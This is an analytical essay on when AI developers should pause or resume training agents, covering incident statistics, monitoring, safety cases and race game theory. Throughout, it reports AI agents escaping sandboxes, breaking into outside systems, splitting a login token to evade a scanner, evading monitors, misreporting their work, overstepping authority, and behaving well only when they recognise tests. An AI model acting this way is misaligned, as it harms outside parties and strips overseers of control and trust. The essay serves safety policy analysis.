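Pausing does not account for all of this work. Nolan reported that the engineers had started moving in April, months before Anthropic discovered the break-ins. Much of the work also protects the company's main product from theft, so a developer with no concern about dangerous AI would still have reason to do some of it.

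Anthropic's sales were still growing fast in October, so the summer pause did them no obvious damage. If the lost weeks of RL delayed later models or made them worse, the damage to sales would take longer to appear.

### Would a developer stop for longer?

OpenAI and Anthropic halted training, testing, internal use and releases in 2026 without waiting for rivals to agree. A company can therefore stop some work on its own despite competition.

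It is much less clear that either company would stop for long. Among the pauses with a stated length, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was the longest, and OpenAI's two training halts each ended within two weeks. Anthropic also describes its November measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time, and the 14-day wait as an experiment, so it can drop them if they become too burdensome.

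Neither company was in a weak position when it paused. OpenAI held back its largest run while it was preparing to release Astra, which was far better at cyberattacks than its previous model. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its record stock market listing.

To Nolan, the two companies appear to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Short pauses fit that description, but we would also expect them from a sincere company whose problem took two weeks to fix, so we can't infer much about motives from their length alone.

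Condon reported that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan that ad hoc decisions were not enough and that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

Anthropic's decision in January should be more informative than the pauses of 2026. If Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its security by then and OpenAI is selling a better model, Anthropic will be under scrutiny from new shareholders and could lose customers by delaying longer.

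## What evidence would justify slowing agents, and what would justify resuming?

In January, Anthropic has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to start pretraining its next model. It could base that decision on tests of what its models can do, on records of what agents have already done, or on how well its staff can monitor them. All of this evidence can be misleading, and most of it can show that an agent is dangerous more easily than it can show that one is safe.

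### When is a delay worth its cost?

A delay is worth it when the expected harm it averts is greater than the benefits it postpones:

**(p₀ − p₁) × H > C**

Here p₀ is the probability of a catastrophe if the developer goes ahead now, p₁ is the probability if it waits, H is the size of the harm, and C is the loss from waiting.

If the botnet that Amodei fears would do $300 billion of damage, a six-week delay that lowered its probability from 5% to 4% would avert an expected $3 billion, and would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. If staff spent the six weeks doing what they would have done anyway, the probability would stay at 5% and the delay would avert nothing, however large the harm. The delay could even raise the risk if a less careful rival took the lead.

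This is why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 but supports pacing now that models are, in his words, "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. In the formula's terms, he believes a month of delay now lowers the probability of catastrophe much more than it would have then.

He also has a personal reason to worry about delay, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. If he is right, slowing the whole field could lead to more deaths. Delaying one company's next model would do much less harm, because medical researchers could keep using the existing models.

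People disagree widely about the size of the risk. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, puts the probability of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Amodei, as thezvi quotes him, thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". They could still agree on a delay, but they would both have to believe that waiting lowers the risk. Lowering the probability of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point could justify a long wait.

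### Tests of dangerous ability

Capability tests can warn a developer before anyone gets hurt. When Astra broke out of a hardened browser in testing, one success was enough for OpenAI to learn that the model could do it. A failure would have been much weaker evidence that it couldn't, since testers can miss what a model is able to do. These tests are therefore better at justifying a slowdown than a decision to resume.

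The tests are also getting too easy to measure time horizons precisely. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a law had required a pause at a 24-hour time horizon, nobody could have told from this estimate whether the model was over the limit.

OpenAI's preferred yardstick, perplexity, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on finding tasks that a model fails. But it measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the figures OpenAI published in November show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed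 most of the progress that turned chatbots into useful agents.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Decisions to slow or resume agents would therefore have to rest mainly on the other evaluations that OpenAI would use alongside it.

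An agent's ability doesn't show how it will behave. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, for two reasons that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave in an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at staying within its authority. It pushed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

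Comparing two models like this is much easier than estimating absolute risk. OpenAI didn't need to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra would mislead the engineer at the online shop, only that it was more likely to do so than the model it would replace. But a series of models could each pass by being slightly safer than the last, even if the first was never safe enough.

### What incident rates can show

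Incidents are harder to dismiss because an agent has actually done what people were worried about, but working out how often agents will do it again is much harder.

In AISI's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). With so few runs, the true rate could be quite different. The 95% Wilson interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

This range combines models with very different results. Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%. The other six models together had one such run out of 79. AISI's result is therefore good evidence for restricting Mythos 5 in this kind of test, but much weaker evidence about agents in general.

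The choice of which runs to count can change the answer even more. Anthropic found six break-ins among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. But agents in properly sealed tests couldn't reach a real company, so they couldn't have broken into one. Counting those runs lowers the rate without showing that the agents behaved any better.

Suppose instead that a developer sees no incidents at all. If the true rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record. If all 122 of AISI's runs had been clean, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2.5%. At that rate, about 30 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board would have broken the rules even if none had influenced another.

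To show that the incident rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million runs without an incident. If one run goes wrong, it needs about 4.7 million in total. This much testing can be justified because, even at a rate of one in a million, a company whose agents do a million tasks a day would expect about one incident a day.

Whether anyone can do this many runs depends on how long each task takes. With 10,000 agents running at once, three million one-hour tasks would take less than two weeks. If each task took three days, the test would last about two and a half years, and by then the model would be obsolete. Developers therefore can't test agents that work on long tasks, the kind they most want to build, as thoroughly in this way.

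These calculations also assume that the runs are independent, meaning that one doesn't affect another, which isn't true when agents cooperate. Suppose the three million runs took place in groups of 1,200, and each group either stayed within the rules or broke them together. The developer would have only 2,500 independent results, and could claim at most that fewer than about one group in 830 would break the rules. Testing each agent alone would restore independence, but it would remove the kind of messages that agents used to persuade each other to join the attack on Hugging Face.

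Unrealistic tests cause a similar problem, because millions of them can all miss the same behavior. In July, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board had never been solved by any model. A developer could run its agents on three million solvable tasks without an incident and learn very little about what they do when a task is impossible.

The count of misalignment incidents should also include failed escape attempts. If OpenAI improves its sandboxes, fewer agents will escape, even if just as many try. thezvi wants OpenAI to treat an attempt as a misalignment incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This would give the company more data and let it measure how often agents misbehave separately from how often the sandbox holds.

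### Monitorability and test awareness

Counting attempts works only if someone can see them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that monitorability depends partly on whether a model writes down what it intends to do. A model that writes "I'll delete the failing test" before doing so is easier to monitor than one that deletes the test without comment.

Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. This doesn't show that it would try to without being told, but its ability to evade them still gives OpenAI a reason to slow down, because it makes the company's other evidence less reliable. A month without alerts is much weaker evidence of safety if the monitors miss half of all misbehavior than if they catch nearly all of it.

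Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it out. A developer could then lose much of its ability to see what its agents are planning, even if no agent tries to hide its plans.

OpenAI replies that Astra rarely tries to evade its monitors. That claim rests on tests, so it matters whether Astra can recognise them. Suppose an unsafe model would misbehave in half of all real situations, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It would then misbehave in half of the remaining 10%, or 5% of all tests. It would have about a 36% chance of passing 20 tests in a row, compared with about one in a million if it recognised none. If it recognised every test, it would pass them all, however many were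 run.

Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Mythos 5, for example, published its malicious software package after convincing itself that it was in a simulation. A developer needs to know how a model behaves when it believes a test is real, which may differ from model to model.

OpenAI now recommends tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested and setting "blocking thresholds", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also recommends that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning during training. If a grader marked a model down for writing "this looks like a test", the model might learn to omit the sentence while still recognising tests. The threshold would then cover only the cases where the model writes that it recognises a test.

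The most convincing tests would resemble ordinary work so closely that a model couldn't tell the difference. Monitoring real work more directly avoids the problem of a model recognizing a test, but developers can do this only once they have started using the model.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Amodei's first reason for pacing was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Faster research leaves less time to respond to other problems, so it matters even though it isn't harmful in itself and could happen without any agent breaking a rule.

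Suppose safety researchers need six months to develop a reliable way of monitoring a new kind of model. If AI progress doubles in speed, models will advance as much in those six months as they previously would have in a year. Evidence about existing models will also go out of date sooner. A developer that waits for an incident before slowing down might then have to respond with safeguards designed for much weaker agents.

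The measurements are still poor. OpenAI's perplexity figures show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and thezvi thinks they should make people more confident that progress is accelerating. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little test text that the models hadn't seen in training. Anthropic's figures are no easier for outsiders to check.

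That uncertainty supports modest precautions now, such as better measurement and a short wait before developers use a new model for capability research, but it doesn't by itself support a long halt. The case for a long halt would be much stronger if independent measurements showed progress approaching the point where it could keep accelerating without more chips or people.

### Safety cases

On 28 September, during its pause, OpenAI proposed a way to combine these kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL training run.

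*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a company would also have to explain why a system is safe enough to train.

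A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not harm anyone outside the company". The developer might support it with three narrower claims: the agents can't reach the internet, staff would notice and stop them if they did, and they are unlikely to try. Each claim needs its own evidence. In July, all three would have been false for OpenAI's cyber tests. A written case might have exposed at least the lack of monitoring, because someone would have had to describe how the monitoring worked.

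Under OpenAI's guidelines, a developer would use agents and human reviewers to find broken training tasks, and would have its models attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses. It would keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. If staff didn't respond to a high-priority alert in time, the training run would pause automatically.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would write a dissent that identifies flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run. If someone later found a flaw that undermined the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company would immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

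The veto improves on a majority vote because the head of safety could stop a run that everyone else wanted. But everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI. thezvi would also give one to the board and to technical staff. The guidelines apply only to RL, so staff could not rely on the same case to give the finished model access to the company's code or sell it to customers.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and says the new complexity at each level of AI ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, argues that AI companies should resemble nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human errors. OpenAI could adopt many of those industries' safety practices, such as having a second person check that monitoring is on, even if it can't fully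 explain its models or calculate the risk as precisely.

### Who should have to prove what?

With this much uncertainty, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer will usually have to wait if it must prove that its agents are safe, but it can usually continue if critics must prove that the agents are dangerous.

OpenAI accepts the burden of proof for full recursive self-improvement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company says developers should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI's safety-case proposal also places the burden on the developer. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that safe AI was impossible places it on his critics instead.

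There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers. They hold most of the evidence and receive most of the revenue, while much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that a company should be allowed to do RL only if it can guarantee that its agents won't interfere with other people's systems, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the company's problem.

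A literal guarantee is too much to ask of almost any technology. thezvi would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did, but thinks unlimited damage is very different. That distinction seems right. The online shop can reasonably use an agent that occasionally breaks its payment page. A developer about to run thousands of agents with strong hacking skills should have to show much stronger evidence of safety, because no insurer or refund could repair the damage from a persistent botnet.

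### Limits short of a halt

A developer that finds worrying evidence can limit its agents' permissions, internet access, and running time rather than halt the agents. Each limit would affect the agent at the online shop differently, and agents have already found ways around all three.

| Limit | At the online shop | How agents got around it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | It can read the payment log but can't change customer records | They used login details that people or other agents had left behind |
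| Internet access | It can reach the shop's own systems and nothing else | They exploited flaws in services that connected their sandbox to the outside |
| Running time | It stops after 30 minutes unless the engineer extends the task | They left notes, tools and accounts for later agents |

Permissions work best when an agent needs only a few of them, and they are harder to enforce when it can work for days. OpenAI describes a case in which a scanner blocked its long-horizon model after detecting a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. OpenAI has since added a monitor. If it detects a possible attempt to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and ask the user whether to continue.

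OpenAI has restricted internet access the most, banning live access during frontier training. The ban makes training less realistic, since customers will want agents that can use the web. OpenAI's staff can give a model wider access once it reaches internal deployment, but a model that has only worked in a sealed environment might then behave differently. A safety review before each stage helps only if the reviewers account for that possible change.

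Running time gets less attention, although persistence played a large part in the incidents. OpenAI's long-horizon model took an hour to escape its sandbox, while earlier models had given up. A 30-minute limit would probably have prevented that escape, but it would also have prevented much of the work the model was built to do.

A company can also make it quicker to stop an agent. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt output from its research models within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A faster switch would not have helped much in the September incident, though, until the confused staff decided to use it.

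When the evidence concerns a particular fault, limits on the agents are usually better than a halt. They are less disruptive and let researchers keep studying the agents, which makes the delay useful. A halt makes more sense when developers don't yet know how the agents escaped containment, or when monitors can no longer follow what the agents are doing, because the limits may then be failing without anyone noticing. Limits on access also do little about recursive self-improvement, because an agent with no internet connection can still help design its successor.

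### When should work resume?

A developer should resume when it has fixed the problem that made it stop, so it needs to find the cause. OpenAI's guidelines call for researchers to look for the cause of serious misbehaviour by changing one part of the training, or re-running it, and checking how the behaviour responds. If they can make the behaviour appear and disappear, they have probably found the cause. If it stops after they make several changes at once, they may not know which change mattered or whether the fix will last.

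The next step is to test the repair on situations that the engineers didn't use to design it. OpenAI replayed the incidents in which its long-horizon model had misbehaved, which was a sensible minimum, but it had also used those incidents to build its new tests. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model might not try the same thing in each replay. A model that misbehaved in 30% of replays would still get through five in a row without a problem about 17% of the time.

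Someone outside the company should then check the result. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, has agreed to place six people at OpenAI for four months, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. They will assess four claims about whether OpenAI's models work against its intentions:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
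- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI could use these claims as criteria for resuming after a pause, keeping the work on hold if any one of them fails. The last claim matters most, because a lack of known attempts means little if monitors would have missed them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. An outsider might therefore learn that a claim had failed without seeing exactly why.

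Developers would also need to set the standard before they know the results. Pachocki has called on them to agree on which monitoring improvements they need before crossing each capability threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). For example, they might require monitors to catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts, including those by a model told to hide them. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company that fixed it in advance would find it harder to lower the standard when a rival released a better model.

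After that, work should resume in steps. Staff could first give the model short tasks without internet access, then longer tasks, and finally wider permissions. A failure at any step would return the model to the previous one. Each step would also produce evidence from real use, which tests alone can't supply.

Some people object that no evidence would ever be enough. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official, describes how this could happen. The US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over security fears without telling the companies what they had to show. The piece argues that until a standard exists, the government will refuse every request to release such a model. A pause without criteria for ending it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

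Developers could answer that objection for most of today's agents by publishing criteria. They can show that a shop's agent has narrow permissions, that monitors catch planted errors, and that any remaining damage would be small and reversible. They don't need three million runs without a failure, because an occasional failure would be tolerable.

The objection is much stronger for superintelligence. thezvi doubts that following every one of OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban with Senator Bernie Sanders, wants to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". If a system could recognise every test and hide its reasoning from every monitor, a clean record would be very weak evidence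 of safety, and a developer that had promised to wait for good evidence might never be able to build it.

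## Why do developers that want to slow down keep building?

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both say that AI development may need to slow down, and both companies keep training more capable agents. People who defend this usually rely on three premises:

1. Someone will build powerful agents, whether or not any one careful company does.
2. A careful company at the frontier makes the outcome safer.
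3. If that company stops alone, it hands the lead to others.

In September, Amodei wrote that if Anthropic didn't build AI, it would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to build carefully, succeed commercially, and get AI companies to compete on safety.

A developer can accept that others will build agents and still doubt that its own presence helps. If Anthropic closed, an online shop using its agent could switch to one from OpenAI or Google with little disruption. Whether the world became more dangerous would depend on how much Anthropic had been influencing those companies.

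In 2018 OpenAI made a promise that could have taken it out of such a race. It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). The promise helps only if OpenAI is willing to judge that a rival is careful enough, and eight years later OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing.

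### The race to the top

Amodei argues for staying at the frontier on the basis of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a responsible company's practices. He says this race does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Anthropic can publish safety techniques for other companies to use, and its published analyses of risk can help the public oversee the whole industry.

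When one company announces a practice, rivals may copy a weaker version of it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman soon announced that OpenAI would also let independent evaluators in, as Alberto describes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. No law required either company to do this. But thezvi finds that neither has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

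Amodei also admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. It works better for the leading company, which can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic sells a better coding agent, OpenAI has to improve its own or risk losing customers, whether or not it copies any of Anthropic's safety practices.

### When does racing pay?

Suppose there are only two developers, and each chooses to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for the developer making the choice.

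| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If racing alone gives a developer 5, the two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each should race whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 when its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 when its rival races. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had slowed down.

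If racing alone is worth only 3, the developer does best by doing whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Neither developer has a reason to keep racing if the other slows down, but each needs some assurance that the other will.

Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, give a general rule for how much assurance is enough. They were writing about investment in safety, but the rule works equally well for slowing down. A developer should slow down when

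**(p × a) + ((1 − p) × b) > (p × c) + ((1 − p) × d)**

Here *p* is the probability that the rival slows, *a* is the payoff if both slow, *b* if the developer slows alone, *c* if it races alone, and *d* if both race. When *c* is 3, the rule becomes 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the developer should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to slow. When *c* is 5, no probability is high enough to satisfy the rule.

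Askell and colleagues derive five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate: trusting each other more, gaining more from cooperating, losing less by cooperating alone, gaining less from cheating, and fearing a mutual race more. A short pause reduces the loss from cooperating alone. If the payoff for slowing alone were 1.5 instead of 0, a developer in the assurance game would need only a one-in-three chance that its rival would slow too to make slowing worthwhile.

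Some developers have described themselves as being in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed and said it would be better for the world (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026).

These answers are weaker evidence than they seem. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to give the same answers, because it does best if it persuades its rival to slow down and then races alone.

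### Why fear of catastrophe changes the game

Winning a race is worth much less if the winning system causes a catastrophe. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe. A developer that puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% would expect a payoff of 3 from racing alone, which is less than the 4 it would get from slowing together. This moves the developer from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game, as would any risk above 20%.

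But this changes a developer's best response only when its rival slows down. If the rival races anyway, a catastrophe it causes will also harm the developer that slowed down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that if the winner of a race to AGI gains a large enough advantage, competitors will race no matter how large the shared catastrophe might be.

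That conclusion is too strong if each additional racer makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a catastrophe counts as −10, much worse than losing, and the rival's racing alone creates a 40% risk of one. A developer that stays out can expect −4. If it joins in and the risk stays at 40%, it can expect −2.8, so it should race. If joining in raises the risk to 60%, it can expect −5.2, so it should stay out even though its rival won't. A company that fears catastrophe and says it races only because others do must believe that its own racing adds fairly little to the danger.

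In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that keep developing until they stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leader has gone. When that risk is high compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop only if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a predictable point. If they find out slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster, because neither expects that the other would respond in time if it stopped.

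They then suppose that each company suspects its rival might never stop. When trust is low enough, both companies race until disaster. Seeing a rival's decision sooner usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can make things worse, because each company prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow the companies to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of it. The companies care only about their own profits, which a disaster would end. Starting level with safety, the two companies together do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing if

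**λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)**

where λ is the effective yearly risk from racing, *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible speed of development, and α − β is how fast each company's profits grow when both develop at full speed.

For example, suppose racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the full speed of development. Slowing to match it would cost each company half of its growth, or 5 percentage points a year, so slowing down is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of at least 5% a year. The faster profits grow, the higher the risk has to be to justify slowing down. This made slowing down harder to justify in 2026, when agents were making revenue grow very quickly.

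A company may be tempted to race even when pacing is better for both companies. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk both companies race, at intermediate risk they might race or pace, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if a company can keep new models secret for a while before releasing them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. But companies that also care about harm to the public would find pacing easier than those in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

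### More competitors and more information

With two developers, each has only one rival to trust. Suppose instead that a developer has three rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of slowing down. The chance that all three slow down is about 51%. If one racing rival is enough to spoil a slowdown, then in the assurance game above, a developer that would slow down if it faced any one of these rivals alone should not slow down when it faces all three.

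*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that extra competitors can also make each team less careful. In the paper's model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

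Teams also differ from one race to another in how hostile they are. At a hostility of 0, a team doesn't mind which team builds a working AI. At 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of

**s = μ / (e × n)**

up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is hostility and *n* is the number of teams. With μ = 1 and full hostility, two teams would each choose 0.5, and five would each choose 0.2. Using the formulas that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman derive for different levels of information gives the following probabilities of disaster:

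| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving hostility lowers the risk in every row, and removes it completely for two teams that know nothing. This matters for Amodei's argument because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A developer that sees a rival's success as nearly as bad as a disaster will accept a lot of risk to stop that rival.

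Armstrong and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader takes more risks when it knows its nearest rival is close behind. This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that secrecy makes pacing harder.

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once, so they can use what they know about rivals to judge how much risk they need to take to win, but not to cooperate. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, companies can see what a rival is doing and respond. In 2026, developers could already see from public rankings how close their rivals' released models were to their own. They knew much less about whether a rival had slowed down internally, which is information that would help them slow down together.

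Askell and colleagues also point out that AI development may have no finish line. Companies that expect to compete for years can reward a rival for cooperating or punish it for cheating, which makes cooperation easier. If a company could suddenly pull far ahead, the race would be closer to a single contest, and the threat of later punishment would be weak. Full recursive self-improvement might create that situation, so developers would find it easier to build trust before they approached it.

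### How close are the competitors?

By late 2026 the leading US developers were very close in model performance. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, according to Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* placed Neon third overall, just behind larger and slower models, so stronger models than these three were available.

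This is good evidence that powerful agents would exist without Anthropic. It also makes cooperation harder, because when rivals are close, a company that alone keeps racing can quickly take the lead. In September, Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. Google's result two months later suggests that a deal between those two companies alone would not be enough. However, a high score on a general index does not show that Google is equally good at using AI to speed up its own research.

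China is further behind. Amodei told the podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he wanted the US to use export controls to keep a two-year lead and spend part of that time on safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. He feared that if the two countries were level at every stage, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. He also thought the evidence of danger was then too weak to make two rival superpowers stop.

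The lead he described in November 2026 was rarely more than six to twelve months, which leaves some time for safety, but less than he had hoped.

A US slowdown might also slow China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind US companies, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. They can train on the output of US models, reuse methods that US companies have shown to work, and obtain secrets by spying.

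The effect of a US slowdown on the gap between US and Chinese developers depends on how the US slows down. If US companies waited an extra six months to release finished models, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But the US companies' capabilities would keep growing, so this would not be pacing.

If US companies instead limited their computing power or their use of AI in research, their lead would shrink but, according to ChinaTalk, probably not disappear. Each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so giving up a large share of it slows progress less than one might expect. China is also short of chips. These are estimates about a policy nobody has tried, but they make it much harder to claim that any US slowdown would hand the lead to China.

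Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were closing the gap with US models and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. A developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it. But if that model is months behind the frontier, it mainly raises the level of AI that everyone can use, including attackers. A pause at the frontier would still have a purpose, because the most capable systems could still be the most dangerous.

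### What did rivals do while others held back?

Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks that autumn, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Neon replaced Argon, which Google had introduced only on 1 October. Neon, which Google built for long agent tasks, can direct several smaller agents at once. Meanwhile, OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was delaying pretraining.

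Google's releases do not show that it sped up to take advantage of its rivals' delays, because it must have trained at least some of these models before those delays. Anthropic and OpenAI also stayed in the market. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol by the time Google released Neon. The events of that autumn are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a developer actually stopped.

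Google's public statements were more cautious than its release schedule. In January, Hassabis said it "may be a good thing" that shortages of parts such as memory chips were slowing AI progress, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He was welcoming a limit that applied to everyone, not offering to slow Google down alone. In September he supported Amodei's proposal for pacing, as did Altman and Musk, who runs xAI.

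Meta's position was less clear. Its chief scientist had signed the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but Alberto does not name Meta's chief executive among Amodei's supporters. In the model with three rivals, a single developer that refuses to slow can keep the others racing.

Companies also risk very little by supporting a joint slowdown while one looks unlikely. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the idea and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve US dominance. The chief executives could therefore back pacing in September without expecting to have to do it soon.

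OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence within hours of Amodei's second essay in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That supports Amodei's belief that companies respond to each other on safety, but a company gives up much less by proposing future limits than by matching a six-week delay.

A developer that slows down alone seems to be at some disadvantage. In October, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

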